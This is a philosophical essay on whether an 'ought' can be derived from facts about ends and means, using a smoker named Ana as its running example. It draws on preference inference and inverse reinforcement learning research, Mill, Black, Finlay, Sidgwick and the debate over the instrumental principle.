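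| Reading of Ana | Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent smoker | 1 | 0 | takes the action with the higher reward |
| Perverse non-smoker | −1 | 0 | takes the action with the lower reward |
| No ends at all | 0 | 0 | smokes whatever the rewards are |
| Addict who wants to stop | 0 | 1 | takes the higher reward except when a craving is strong |

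Further observation would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what Ana does in every situation. Asking her would not help either, because what she tells her doctor is also behavior, and a perverse enough Ana would say the opposite of what served her ends. A forum post by one of the paper's authors, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, notes that if two theories make the same predictions, no evidence will change their relative probability. In physics one could then use either theory, but someone who wants to help Ana must decide whether to buy her cigarettes or throw them away.

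Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't dismiss the perverse reading as absurdly complicated. They measure a reading's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any reading determines Ana's policy, so no reading can be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. The first three readings in the table add only a few lines of code to that description, so they are close to the minimum. We can also turn any reading into one with exactly opposite ends by putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner, since the two signs cancel out.

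They also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the sensible reading is more complex than the extreme ones, because it has to record the details of human bias. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, because one could rig a language to make the sensible reading the shortest. With a reasonable language, the point about minus signs holds even if the conjecture is false, and that point is enough to show that simplicity cannot tell us whether Ana wants to smoke or wants not to.

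People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which ends are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and describe their result as an instance of the is–ought problem. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because the theorem is about inferring what Ana wants from what she does, and what she wants is itself a fact about her psychology. The theorem also concerns only behaviour, so it does not show that evidence about her brain would be useless.

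### Later work on inferring preferences

Since 2018, researchers have mostly studied which assumptions are needed to infer preferences from behaviour, and how wrong those assumptions can be before the inference fails. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) looks for the exact conditions under which an inference about rewards still holds despite a mistaken model of how people choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also studies how much behaviour leaves open about rewards even when the model is right. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone still learning to act well, whose early mistakes would otherwise look like preferences.

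*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests also collecting behaviour on tasks where we already know the rewards, and using it to learn how behaviour relates to rewards. If we know that Ana is trying to win at chess, we can see what sorts of mistakes she makes. But someone has to supply the known rewards and assume that her behaviour at chess is a guide to her behaviour with cigarettes.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a perfect fit between rewards and behaviour proves little, because we can construct rewards that fit any behaviour. Suppose Ana smokes on nine mornings out of ten, and we set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the proportion of mornings on which she takes it. That is about −0.11 for smoking and −2.30 for not smoking. A standard model assumes that people choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential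 of their value. With these rewards, it predicts that Ana smokes on exactly nine mornings in ten.

The trick implies that Ana wants to smoke for its own sake, but she may only want the company of colleagues who smoke outside. The two hypotheses make different predictions about what she will do if her colleagues quit smoking and stay indoors, and the paper suggests that experiments which change people's circumstances could identify what they really want. This improves on passive observation, but it works only if Ana chooses well or nearly well, so it does not rule out the perverse reading.

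*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies the is–ought gap to AI systems that learn values from human choices. Someone may choose A over B because of a deep ethical commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding of the options or a wish to influence the system. The recorded choice is the same each time, and Spizzirri argues that no amount of behavioural data could resolve the ambiguity, because what people choose is logically distinct from what they ought to choose.

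This treats two separate questions as one. Whether Ana misunderstood her options is a question about her mind, and with modest assumptions more data can help to answer it. For example, we could explain the options again and see whether she changes her choice. But we cannot use such data to settle whether she ought to have what she wants, even if we interpret them perfectly. Spizzirri also calls the assumption that people have a utility function, which ranks all outcomes on one scale, "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". The assumption looks more like a descriptive claim about people, which would be false if some of their values cannot be ranked against each other.

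### Ends that nobody can fail to pursue

One way to avoid these difficulties is to make the link between conduct and ends true by definition. The doctrine of revealed preference, once popular in economics, holds that to prefer one thing to another is simply to choose it, or to be disposed to choose it. On this view, there is no hidden fact about what Ana wants that an observer could get wrong.

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, illustrates the drawback of this with the king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who wants above all to be obeyed. When the little prince yawns, the king forbids it. The prince can't help yawning, so the king orders him to yawn. The prince is then too frightened to yawn, so the king orders him to yawn sometimes and sometimes not. When the prince asks him to command a sunset, the king consults an almanac and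 promises one for about twenty to eight that evening. Nobody ever disobeys the king because he fits his orders to what will happen anyway, but this leaves him with no authority over anything.

If whatever Ana does reveals her end, the rule that she ought to pursue her ends is like one of the king's orders, because it requires her to smoke on days when she smokes and not to on days when she doesn't. The economist Amartya Sen similarly wrote that, under the definitions of revealed preference, "you can hardly escape maximizing your own utility, except through inconsistency".

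Hubin thinks that even inconsistency is impossible. The usual example of inconsistent preferences is someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so she will pay a dollar for each of three exchanges and end up where she began. Arnold, a customer at a spa, also ends up where he began after paying a dollar each time to use the jacuzzi, move to the sauna, move to the pool and return to the jacuzzi. But his choices are sensible, because he wanted some time in each. Behaviour alone does not distinguish the two cases, since the first person might also have wanted to own each thing for a while.

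So a genuine ought must be one that it is possible to violate. Hubin agrees with the spirit of this condition but thinks the wording slightly wrong. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, the electric shocks were fake. A subject who refused to give them, because he thought it wrong to harm an innocent person, was following a norm that he could not have violated in that room. What is wrong with the king's orders is that he fits them to what he expects his subjects to do anyway. (The obligations to do the unavoidable, which some logics allow, are idle in much the same way.)

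The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard has used the condition against Hume. Hubin quotes her as saying that Hume identifies a person's end with what she wants most, and what she wants most with what she actually does. On that view, nobody could fail to take the means to her ends. Hubin doubts that this is Hume's view, and replies that a follower of Hume need not hold it anyway.

His example is Amelia, who keeps saying things that provoke conflict with her overbearing mother. She says them voluntarily, and the conflict is predictable, but she is not trying to cause it and would rather avoid it. Under the rule that she ought to serve her ends, she should therefore stop. The rule can also count against what she is trying to do. Suppose she starts pursuing harmony because she believes this will eventually give her a healthy relationship with her mother, which she wants for its own sake.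 If she can achieve that only by standing up for herself, then under the same rule she should give up pursuing harmony.

A Humean can even recommend that she stop valuing a healthy relationship, if she has no hope of having one and keeps neglecting everything else for it. But a Humean cannot criticise her ultimate ends in themselves. Hubin says that demanding such criticism means rejecting the Humean view, not finding a fault in it.

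I think the reply succeeds against the charge that the rule is empty.

It also exposes a weakness in line 2. Amelia's behaviour tends towards conflict, but she does not pursue conflict, want it or benefit from it. So even when "interest" means what the agent pursues, line 2 is true by definition only if "tends towards" means "is an attempt to bring about". An observer can then no longer check line 1 just by watching, because finding out what Amelia is attempting requires assumptions about her beliefs and rationality.

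Korsgaard also objects that a Humean who separates ends from conduct must explain why people ought to pursue what they really want. This objection challenges line 4, and Amelia's case does not resolve it.

### From "desired" to "desirable"

John Stuart Mill seems to infer what people ought to pursue directly from what they do pursue. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he says that the only evidence that anything is desirable is that people actually desire it, just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people actually see it. He uses this to argue that happiness is desirable.

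G. E. Moore made the standard objection in *Principia Ethica* (1903). "Visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" means something like "worth desiring", not "able to be desired". People desire plenty of things that aren't worth desiring. If Mill meant to prove his conclusion from the meaning of the word, Moore is right. The same argument would prove from Ana's cravings that cigarettes are desirable.

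But Mill wrote "evidence", and he had said earlier in the book that answers to questions about ultimate ends can't be proved in the ordinary sense. On a more charitable reading, desire supports a claim about what is desirable without entailing it, just as the way a thing looks supports a claim about its colour. A theory held by Stampe and Graham Oddie, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, would explain why. On this theory, to desire something is for it to appear good to you, which is different from believing that it is good. Something can appear good to Ana when she believes it isn't, just as a stick in water can look bent to someone who knows it is straight.

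This reading makes Mill's step reasonable but weak. The desire for a cigarette is poor evidence that smoking is desirable if we can explain it by nicotine dependence, while nearly everyone's desire to avoid pain is better evidence that avoiding pain is desirable. The step also assumes that what people desire tends to be worth desiring, which we can't establish by counting desires. Mill then argues that because each person's happiness is a good to that person, the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. That conclusion needs a separate argument, because Ana's desire for her own happiness is at most evidence that *her* happiness is desirable.

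### From psychological to ethical egoism

Another attempt starts from a claim about human nature. Psychological egoism is the view that people's motives are ultimately self-interested, and ethical egoism is the view that people morally ought to do whatever best serves their own interests. Tilley (2023), in *On Deducing Ethical Egoism from Psychological Egoism*, examines whether one can derive the second from the first with the help of "ought implies can". The derivation begins like this:

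1. A person can do an act only if she believes that it has some benefit for her.
2. A person morally ought to do an act only if she can do it.
3. So a person morally ought to do an act only if she believes that it has some benefit for her.

This much is valid, but the conclusion is far from ethical egoism, which requires a sufficient condition for a duty as well as the necessary one given here. The condition would also have to depend on what is true, or on what the agent ought rationally to believe, rather than on what she does believe. And it would have to require the greatest benefit rather than just some benefit.

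The premises can even count against ethical egoism. Suppose quitting smoking is the best thing Ana could do for herself, but careless thinking keeps her from seeing any benefit in it. Ethical egoism implies that she morally ought to quit, but line 3 implies that she has no such duty. Tilley concludes that anyone who accepts the two premises must reject ethical egoism in this form.

He finds no such conflict with a version about permissibility, on which an act is morally right exactly when no alternative would be better for the agent. But the best derivation he can find needs extra premises, and two of them are implausible. One is that an act is right only if the agent has a duty to do it, which is false whenever two acts are equally good. The other is that if someone believes an act has some benefit for her, it is at least as good for her as anything else she could do. Ana believes that a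 cigarette will calm her nerves, and it may, but that does not make smoking as good for her as stopping. A third premise, that an act is right if it is at least as good for the agent as any alternative, is half of the conclusion.

A stronger form of psychological egoism would repair the argument. Tilley considers one while discussing the philosopher John Deigh's version of the argument, which replaces "ought implies can" with the idea that it makes no sense to prescribe an act to someone who could have no motive for it. If people could be motivated to do only what was in fact at least as good for them as any alternative, ethical egoism would follow with one or two further assumptions. But this form of psychological egoism is clearly false, as Ana's everyday behavior shows. If it were true, everyone would always do what ethical egoism permits, so no one would ever have to act differently to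 comply with it.

Tilley also tries an argument, adapted from Bruce Russell, that does not use "ought implies can". Its premises are that people have reason to do only what they could reasonably expect to satisfy their desires, and that an adequate moral principle must give everyone a reason to follow it. If psychological egoism is true, these premises support at most a duty to do what one can reasonably expect to satisfy one's desires for things one *sees* as in one's interest. No ethical egoist would accept that duty, because one might have terrible reasons for seeing those things as in one's interest.

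Line 3 would still matter if its premises were true, because nobody would have a duty to relieve another person's suffering unless she saw some benefit to herself in doing so. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt psychological egoism. Others will doubt Tilley's charitable assumption that "can" means the same thing in both premises. Someone who sees nothing to gain from helping a stranger may have no motivation to help, but she is not unable to help in the way she would be if she were locked in another room.

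## What does an ought that is relative to an end assert?

The step from "she wants it, and this is the only way to get it" to "she ought to do it" seems reasonable in many ordinary cases. The philosopher Max Black thought that in some of them the ought simply follows from the facts. Giarolo (2013), in *É possível derivar dever ser de ser?*, sets out the example with which Black argued for this in 1964:

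- Fischer wants to mate Botwinnik.
- The only way to do so is to move the queen.
- So Fischer should move the queen.

Black used "wants" to mean that Fischer is actively looking for the steps that lead to mate, not that he has a passing wish for it. The first premise therefore states Fischer's end, and the second describes the board.

Black held that if you accept both premises and are going to tell Fischer what he should do, you must say "You should move the queen", and that "nothing else will do". According to Jedynak (1967), in *Artykuły o treści etycznej w «The Philosophical Review»*, Black thought that anyone who rejected the conclusion was presumably joking or using words in a different way. But Black allowed that you might accept the premises and give no advice. A spectator who hopes that Botwinnik will win can see the mating move and keep quiet without being irrational. Black thought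 there was a gap between theory and practice, which people close only by choosing to take part in the activity.

Black is right that only one answer will do if the question is how to mate Botwinnik. But suppose the hall is on fire. Fischer still wants to mate Botwinnik, and moving the queen is still the only way, but if someone asks what he should do, he should leave the building. The premises are true, and the conclusion that he should move the queen is false unless "should" means something like "should, in order to mate Botwinnik".

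### Two replies to Black

One reply is that the argument has a hidden premise. Giarolo thinks Black's second premise really means "if Fischer wants to mate Botwinnik, he should move the queen", which would mean the premises contained a "should" from the start. This reading is unconvincing, since a spectator can work out that only the queen move mates without having any view about what Fischer should do. The conditional is more plausibly a further premise that Black left out. Black's other example has a similar omission. Its premises are that an action will cause pain and that its consequences are otherwise the same as those of not doing it, and Black concluded that one ought not to do it. Giarolo replies that this follows only if we add that causing pain is wrong.

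The other reply is that "should" is used differently in the conclusion than in the premises. According to Jedynak, M. F. Cohen argued in 1965 that a should-statement permits or encourages an action and is neither true nor false. If so, true premises can't guarantee a true conclusion. The logician Georg Henrik von Wright made the related point that people can use the same words to issue a rule or to report one. Someone who says "You may park in front of my house" might be giving a guest permission or telling her about the local parking rules.

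Cohen's claim is too strong for chess. Years after a game, two commentators can disagree about whether Fischer should have moved the queen and settle the matter by analysing the position, without encouraging anyone to do anything. So in at least one use of "should", a should-statement is true or false depending on the position on the board.

A commenter on a forum post by Luke Muehlhauser (username lukeprog) combines the two replies. The commenter says that "ought" can express an injunction or only describe a causal path from the present situation to another. To derive an injunction from "A desires C" and "B will produce C", we need the extra premise that A should get what it desires. According to the commenter, people overlook this premise because the argument doesn't need it when "ought" only describes the path.

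### Finlay's analysis

The philosopher Stephen Finlay has a detailed theory of what the descriptive use means. One of his examples is advice Ana's doctor might give her: "If you want to live to see your grandchildren, you ought to stop smoking." Finlay thinks the words "if you want" are misleading and that "in order that" expresses the meaning better. His other main example is "In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd." This can be true even if Max has no wish to evade arrest, and even if he has a duty to give himself up. People who agree about that duty can still discuss, as a technical question, what he ought to do in order to get away.

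Finlay defines "ought" alongside "must" and "may". Let *e* be the end, *p* the action, and C the circumstances, which include the laws of nature and the situation just before the action. Then:

- "In order that *e*, it must be that *p*" means that *p* is true in every possible world where C and *e* hold.
- "In order that *e*, it may be that *p*" means that *p* is true in at least one such world.
- "In order that *e*, it ought to be that *p*" means that *p* is more likely, given C and *e*, than any relevant alternative to *p*.

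If "likely" and "relevant" are not normative words, these definitions contain none. The definitions also connect advice with prediction. "It ought to rain tomorrow" means, roughly, that rain is more likely than the alternatives. Finlay holds that "ought" means the same in advice as in prediction, and that advice differs only in adding an end to the circumstances.

The third definition seems backwards. Someone advising Max wants to know how likely he is to escape if he mingles with the crowd, but the definition concerns how likely he is to have mingled with the crowd if he escapes. Finlay's solution is to leave Max's inclinations out of the circumstances, so that each option is equally likely to begin with. Suppose Max has a 60% chance of escaping through the crowd and an 80% chance through the back door. The table shows how likely each route is, given that he escapes.

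| | Crowd | Back door |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of escape by this route | 60% | 80% |
| Likelihood of this route given escape, if he is equally likely to choose either | 43% | 57% |
| Likelihood of this route given escape, if he is nine times as likely to choose the crowd | 87% | 13% |

If we left Max's inclinations in, as in the last row, the definition would imply that he ought to use the crowd because he probably will. Once we take them out, the most likely route given success is also the one most likely to succeed. So in order to evade arrest, Max ought to use the back door.

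If stopping smoking is the only way for Ana to see her grandchildren, then she stops in every world where she sees them. So as long as she has some chance of seeing them, she must stop in order to see them, and therefore she ought to. Line 3 is enough to establish this, and lines 1, 2 and 4 are unnecessary because what she pursues or wants makes no difference. Changing which worlds are superb does not change what is likely, so an ought of this kind is not normative by Russell's test, and the inference is not an exception to Hume's law.

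One objection is that the surest means to an end is often not the one we would recommend. Max's surest way to evade arrest, for example, might be to shoot himself. Finlay replies that when people talk about evading arrest they usually mean evading it unharmed, and that they may leave immoral or self-destructive options out of the comparison. He also says that someone who considers cost or safety is usually weighing one end against others, which is a different kind of judgement. These replies fit the way people talk, but they imply that we often can't tell what an ought-sentence asserts without knowing much about the conversation.

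### How the context supplies an end

People seldom state the end by saying "in order that", but Finlay describes several ways a listener can work it out. Someone may have just mentioned it, or the thing under discussion may have an obvious function, as a clock or a guide dog does. When the speaker is giving advice, the end is normally one the person being advised already has. Failing all these, it may be something everyone present urgently wants.

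Finlay believes that moral oughts have the same structure. "Citizens ought not to condone their government's practicing torture" might mean that they ought not to, in order that innocent people do not suffer. "Grover ought to brush his teeth more often" might mean that he ought to, in order to preserve his health. The oughts of law and etiquette depend on other ends, such as complying with the law or not causing offence. This explains how it can be true that someone legally ought to do something but morally ought not to.

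Cases where the listener does not have the end are harder to explain. If you tell Max that he ought to mingle with the crowd and then learn that he isn't trying to escape, you will probably take it back. But you probably won't take back telling Grover that he ought to brush his teeth, even if you learn that he doesn't care about his health. Foot's club secretary does not take back his instruction about the smoking room either. This suggests that some oughts do not depend on an end.

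Finlay's answer draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how people convey more than their words literally mean. A speaker who leaves the end unstated talks as though everyone present shared it. When some obviously don't, listeners take the remark as a demand that they share it. A parent makes the same kind of demand by announcing "In this family, we do not belch at the dinner table!" just after someone has belched. On Finlay's view, the force of moral talk comes from such demands, and "ought" still means only that something would serve an end.

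This explains well why people go on saying "you ought to" to someone who doesn't care, but it gives that person no reason to start caring. If Grover asks why he ought to preserve his health, the speaker can name a further end, which Grover may not share either, or repeat the demand. Finlay suggests that "Grover ought to preserve his health" may mean only that he ought to preserve it in order to preserve it. That is trivially true, but people use trivial truths to make a point, as when they say "a fact is a fact". Finlay admits that this interpretation is speculative.

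The theory also has an awkward consequence for moral disagreement. Suppose one person says the government ought to torture a prisoner, relative to the end of getting information, and another says it ought not to, relative to the end that nobody suffers. Both claims could be true. Finlay accepts that the disagreement would then lie in the conflicting demands they express. But people who argue about torture usually think the other side's claim is false.

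### The detachment problem

Kant's poisoner shows why it matters whether an ought carries its end with it. Consider this argument:

- If you want to kill discreetly, you ought to use poison.
- You want to kill discreetly.
- So you ought to use poison.

The inference has the form "if A, then B; A; so B", which is about as secure as any form of argument. Both premises could be true of a murderer, yet it should not follow that he ought, without qualification, to use poison, because he ought not to kill anyone. Philosophers call this the detachment problem because the conclusion detaches the second half of the conditional from the first.

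Several solutions weaken the first premise. It might be true only of people who ought to have the end, or it might mean only that a person who wants to kill has *a* reason to use poison. A third proposal gives the "ought" wide scope, so that the murderer ought either to use poison or to give up his end. Finlay objects that all of these change what the sentence seems to mean.

His own solution is that the premise means something like "given that you kill discreetly, poison is the most likely method". That condition is about what you do, not what you want, so nothing follows if we add that you want to kill discreetly. If we added instead that you *will* kill discreetly, we could conclude at most that you will probably use poison, which is a prediction and not advice.

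Many linguists instead use Angelika Kratzer's framework, in which the context of an ought-sentence supplies a set of possible worlds and an "ordering source", a standard that ranks them. An action ought to happen if it happens in all the best of those worlds. In the poisoner example, the first premise is true if we rank worlds by how well they satisfy his aims. The conclusion is also true by that standard, but it is false if we rank worlds by morality. So the argument seems to prove too much only because the listener switches standards at the last line.

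Finlay and Kratzer agree that an ought is always relative to something. Kratzer's framework handles speed, cost and safety more easily, since a ranking can take account of many things at once. But in the simple form given here, it doesn't explain why Max ought to use the back door. He escapes in all the best worlds, through the crowd in some and through the back door in others, so it doesn't follow that he ought to take either route. To favor the surer route, we have to add probabilities, which Finlay includes from the start. Neither theory establishes whether there is one end or ranking that people really ought to go by.

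### A logic for means and ends

Yan and He (2025), in *A logic for instrumental obligation*, take up Finlay's "in order that" and turn it into a formal logic. They think the relation between an action and its goal is causal, so they use causal models, in which equations fix the value of some variables from the values of others. To find out what an action would lead to, we set its variable by hand, ignoring whatever would normally determine it, and use the equations to calculate the rest. A separate priority ordering ranks the possible outcomes. "In order that X, it ought to be that Y" is then true if three conditions hold:

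1. X is not already the case.
2. Bringing about Y would bring about X.
3. No other way of bringing about X would lead to a better outcome.

In their example, John's doctor has told him to lose weight. Doing more sport or taking pills would work, but the pills have side effects. The ordering puts avoiding side effects first and losing weight second. Sport leads to weight loss without side effects, so to lose weight, John ought to do more sport.

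Yan and He prove that their axioms are sound and complete, meaning that one can derive from them exactly the formulas true in every model of this kind. They also show that the logic is NP-complete, so testing whether a formula can be true is about as hard as in ordinary propositional logic.

The logic avoids the detachment problem in much the same way as Finlay's theory. None of the three conditions concerns what the agent wants, and the third compares an action only with other ways of reaching the same goal. So it can be true that someone ought to use poison in order to kill discreetly, however low killing ranks in the ordering.

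The two accounts differ in other respects. Yan and He say that the ordering reflects objective moral or normative principles, and they do not try to derive it from facts. If the ordering changed, what John ought to do could change even if the effects of sport and pills stayed the same. Finlay's definition includes no such ordering. Yan and He's second condition also requires the action to be enough to achieve the goal. The only claim in line 3 is that stopping smoking is necessary for Ana to see her grandchildren. If she might stop and still die young, then on Finlay's definition she ought to stop in order to see them, but on Yan and He's she need not.

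### Sidgwick's objection

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that an ought relative to an end asserts more than a connection between means and end. His example is a physician who says, "If you wish to be healthy you ought to rise early." In Sidgwick's view, this advice rests on the physiological fact that early rising is indispensable to health, but the word "ought" also implies "the unreasonableness of adopting an end and refusing to adopt the means".

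A commenter put Sidgwick's point to Muehlhauser in a discussion on the same forum. In his post, Muehlhauser had translated the advice that people who want to lose weight ought to eat fewer calories than they use into a prediction that if they do so, they will get what they want, or are more likely to. He replied that he could explain the unreasonableness too, since it would be somewhat irrational to *expect* good health while not rising early, if the doctor is right.

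But Sidgwick had a different mistake in mind. Someone who stays in bed and expects to be healthy anyway has a false belief. The person Sidgwick would call unreasonable predicts correctly: she wants to be healthy but stays in bed, fully expecting to be ill. Ana can likewise light a cigarette while believing everything her doctor has told her about her chances.

Others in the discussion pressed the same point. One argued that if a causal claim can account for "if you want to stretch, you ought to stand", then the claim that a drowning child will not survive without your help can account for "you ought to save that drowning child, whatever you want". Muehlhauser answered that this takes the child's survival as an end, so the ought is still hypothetical. His critic replied that Muehlhauser was also assuming that people ought to pursue the means to their ends. Muehlhauser denied this, saying that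 he had only translated "ought" into a prediction. The critic then objected that a prediction is neutral, whereas someone who says "ought" is favouring something. Muehlhauser offered to add "and I have positive affect toward you standing" to the translation, but this only describes his feelings.

The commenter who had quoted Sidgwick also asked why Muehlhauser's version needed an "if you want". If "you should" means only that an action is an effective means to some end, its truth does not depend on what you want. Muehlhauser agreed that the condition added little. On Finlay's definition, Ana's wishes likewise do not affect whether the "ought" claim is true.

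Finlay can reply that Sidgwick's account does not fit every case. You can judge that a murderer ought to use poison to escape detection without thinking that he would be unreasonable to use a knife, since you may not know whether he cares about being caught. That is a good reason to think that *some* oughts are only reports about means. It doesn't show that the physician's remark is one of them, because the physician is speaking to someone who wishes to be healthy. It is a further question whether it is irrational to refuse the means to one's own end. Moore and Derek Parfit raise another, which is whether a definition in purely factual terms could ever capture what "ought" means.

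### Valid or authoritative

Line 5 of the five-line argument says that Ana ought to stop smoking. If this is an end-relative ought, it means that she ought to stop in order to see her grandchildren, and line 3 establishes that. But it is also true that she ought to buy cigarettes in order to maintain her supply of nicotine. The two claims do not conflict, because they are relative to different ends, so they do not help her decide whether to stop.

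She might choose between the two ends by appealing to a third, such as doing what she will regret least. Finlay considers a case where there is no third end. Cepheus, the king in the Greek myth, must sacrifice either his kingdom or his daughter Andromeda, and we suppose that he cares about nothing else. If he asks which he ought to choose, Finlay's theory implies that there is no intelligible normative question for him to answer. Finlay accepts this, but thinks that Cepheus can still decide what *to do*, and that people may confuse this with finding out what they ought to do.

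Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues more generally that even if there are mind-independent truths about what we ought to do, and we know many of them, knowing them does not settle what to do. Those who believe in authoritative oughts will dispute this, because they think an authoritative ought does settle it. Clarke-Doane's claim is much harder to dispute for end-relative oughts, since Ana can know everything about which actions serve which ends and still wonder whether to stop.

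Suppose, then, that line 5 is an authoritative ought. This is what Ana wants to know, but it does not follow from lines 1 to 3, even with an end-relative version of line 4. An argument that used "ought" in one sense in line 4 and the other in line 5 would be invalid, just as it is when "interest" changes its meaning partway through. Line 4 therefore has to be authoritative as well. It then implies that agents really ought to take the necessary means to whatever their interests are, and if "interest" means what an agent pursues or wants, that includes the poisoner. Defenders of the argument therefore need either a narrower sense of "interest" or a weaker principle in place of line 4. Sidgwick's remark suggests one such principle, that the poisoner can't reasonably keep his end while refusing the means, which leaves open whether he should have that end.

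## Can the rule to take the means to one's ends supply the missing premise?

Few people would disagree with Sidgwick that it is unreasonable to adopt an end and refuse the means. That makes the instrumental principle, the rule that one should take the necessary means to one's ends, an obvious candidate to replace line 4. But philosophers use the name for two different rules:

- The transmission principle: if you ought to achieve E, and M is necessary for E, then you ought to do M.
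- The coherence requirement: do not intend E, believe that you will achieve it only if you intend M, and yet fail to intend M.

The transmission principle concerns what an agent ought to do, while the coherence requirement concerns whether her intentions and beliefs fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone who intends to drink a gin and tonic and has mistaken petrol for gin. If she decides to mix the petrol with tonic, her intentions and beliefs fit together. But even if she ought to have a gin and tonic, it does not follow that she ought to mix petrol with tonic, because that would not get her one.

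### Passing an ought from ends to means

If Ana ought to live to see her grandchildren, and can do so only by stopping smoking, the transmission principle implies that she ought to stop, which is line 5. But the argument now starts from a claim about what she ought to achieve, and lines 1 to 3 contain no such claim. The principle yields an ought about the means only from an ought about the end. The two-world model needed an added normative premise for the same reason.

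The transmission principle is safer than line 4 because it starts from what an agent ought to achieve. It does not imply that the poisoner ought to use poison, since he ought not to kill anyone.

Some philosophers reject even this principle. Jackson and Pargetter imagined Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission. If he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review. It seems that he ought to decline, even though he must accept in order to do something he ought to do. Ana's case would be similar if she could stop only by taking a place at a clinic, but would deprive someone else of the place and then not turn up. Benjamin Kiesewetter replies that if Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline, he cannot do everything he ought to do. Critics who rely on this case may therefore have to deny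 that people can always do everything they ought to do.

Principles about sufficient means, meaning those that are enough to achieve the end, face a more serious problem. Killing yourself would end your hunger as surely as eating a sandwich, but most people would deny that hunger gives you any reason to do it. An example by Ryan Millsap shows that if reasons pass to both necessary and sufficient means, a reason to do one thing becomes a reason to do everything. Suppose Ana has reason to stop smoking. She cannot stop without doing at least one of stopping smoking and robbing a bank, so she has reason to do at least one of them. Robbing a bank is sufficient for that, so she has reason to rob a bank. The five-line argument avoids this problem because line 3 concerns only necessary means.

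### What the coherence requirement forbids

The coherence requirement looks more promising, because it applies to people regardless of what they ought to achieve. A person violates it if, at the same time, she intends an end E, believes she will achieve E only if she intends the means M, and does not intend M.

Each part of this definition excludes a case that is not incoherent. The person must intend the end, not merely want it, as with Kant's hypothetical imperatives. They must believe that they need to *intend* the means. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth can know that she will cause pain without intending the pain. She would be incoherent only if she did not intend to use her instruments. The person must also believe that they need to intend the means *now*. A new doctoral student knows that she will have to submit final paperwork in several years, but she can wait until then to form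 the intention to do so.

Because of the restriction about time, Ana can smoke today without being incoherent if she intends to live to see her grandchildren and accepts that she must stop one day, but thinks that next year will be soon enough. Smoking today may still be unwise. Joseph Raz has noted that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be very rare. So let us suppose that Ana intends to live to see her grandchildren, believes that she will do so only if she now forms the intention to stop smoking, and still does not form it.

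An observer can tell that she is incoherent without knowing anything about lungs. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, contrast this structural kind of rationality with "substantive" rationality, which usually means responding properly to reasons. People who disagree about whether an end is worth pursuing can still agree that it is structurally irrational to keep the end and refuse the means. This suits an argument that starts from whatever interests an agent has, but it also means that a poisoner who refuses to buy poison makes the same mistake as Ana.

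### The ruler and his rival

Consider a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival, but who has no such intention. He is incoherent. What rationality requires of him depends on how we read the rule:

- Narrow scope: if you intend E and believe that you will achieve it only if you intend M, then rationality requires you to intend M.
- Wide scope: rationality requires you either to intend M, or to give up the intention to achieve E, or to give up the belief that links them.

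On the narrow reading, two facts about the ruler's mind are enough for rationality to require him to intend the murder. If people ought to do what rationality requires, he ought to intend it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because he has given himself a duty to plan a murder merely by intending to stay in power. *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (Rippon 2011) gives another example. On this reading, if you had no reason to drink a glass of petrol, you could give yourself one by adopting the aim of filling your stomach with whatever liquid is to hand.

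On the wide reading, the rule does not require the ruler to intend the murder, because he can also comply by giving up power. Rippon compares the inference to an invalid argument about a cat. Necessarily, if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. But even if the cat is on the mat, it does not follow that something is *necessarily* on the mat, since the cat could have been elsewhere. Similarly, rationality may require that *if* the ruler intends to stay in power, he intends the murder. Although he does intend to stay in power, it does not follow that rationality requires him to intend the murder.

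The table applies both readings to the ruler and to two of Ana's ends.

| End | Means believed necessary | Narrow scope requires | Wide scope requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler stays in power | Killing his rival | Intending to kill him | Intending to kill him, giving up power, or dropping the belief |
| Ana sees her grandchildren | Stopping smoking | Intending to stop | Intending to stop, giving up the end, or dropping the belief |
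| Ana keeps up her supply of nicotine | Buying cigarettes | Intending to buy them | Intending to buy them, giving up the end, or dropping the belief |

The wide reading protects the rival, but it blocks line 5 in the same way. It implies that Ana should not combine three things: intending to live long enough to see her grandchildren, believing that this requires an intention to stop, and not intending to stop. She could comply either by deciding to stop or by no longer intending to live that long.

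A defender of the five-line argument might keep the narrow reading and say that what rationality requires is not always what one authoritatively ought to do. The result about the ruler is then no objection, but the requirement on Ana is no longer authoritative either, so it does not establish that she really ought to stop.

In 1983, Stephen Darwall used the same distinction against an argument closely related to the five-line one. Kiesewetter and Worsnip reconstruct that argument as follows: (1) it is irrational not to intend what one believes to be the means to one's ends; (2) so anyone who does not intend the means is failing to respond to her reasons; (3) so her reasons depend on her ends. In an example adapted from Darwall, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible, which Jo believes is with a cleaver. It would be irrational of Jo not to intend to use the cleaver, so by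 this argument Jo has a strong reason to use it. Darwall rejects step 2 because Jo's irrationality may be mere incoherence, which implies nothing about what Jo has reason to do.

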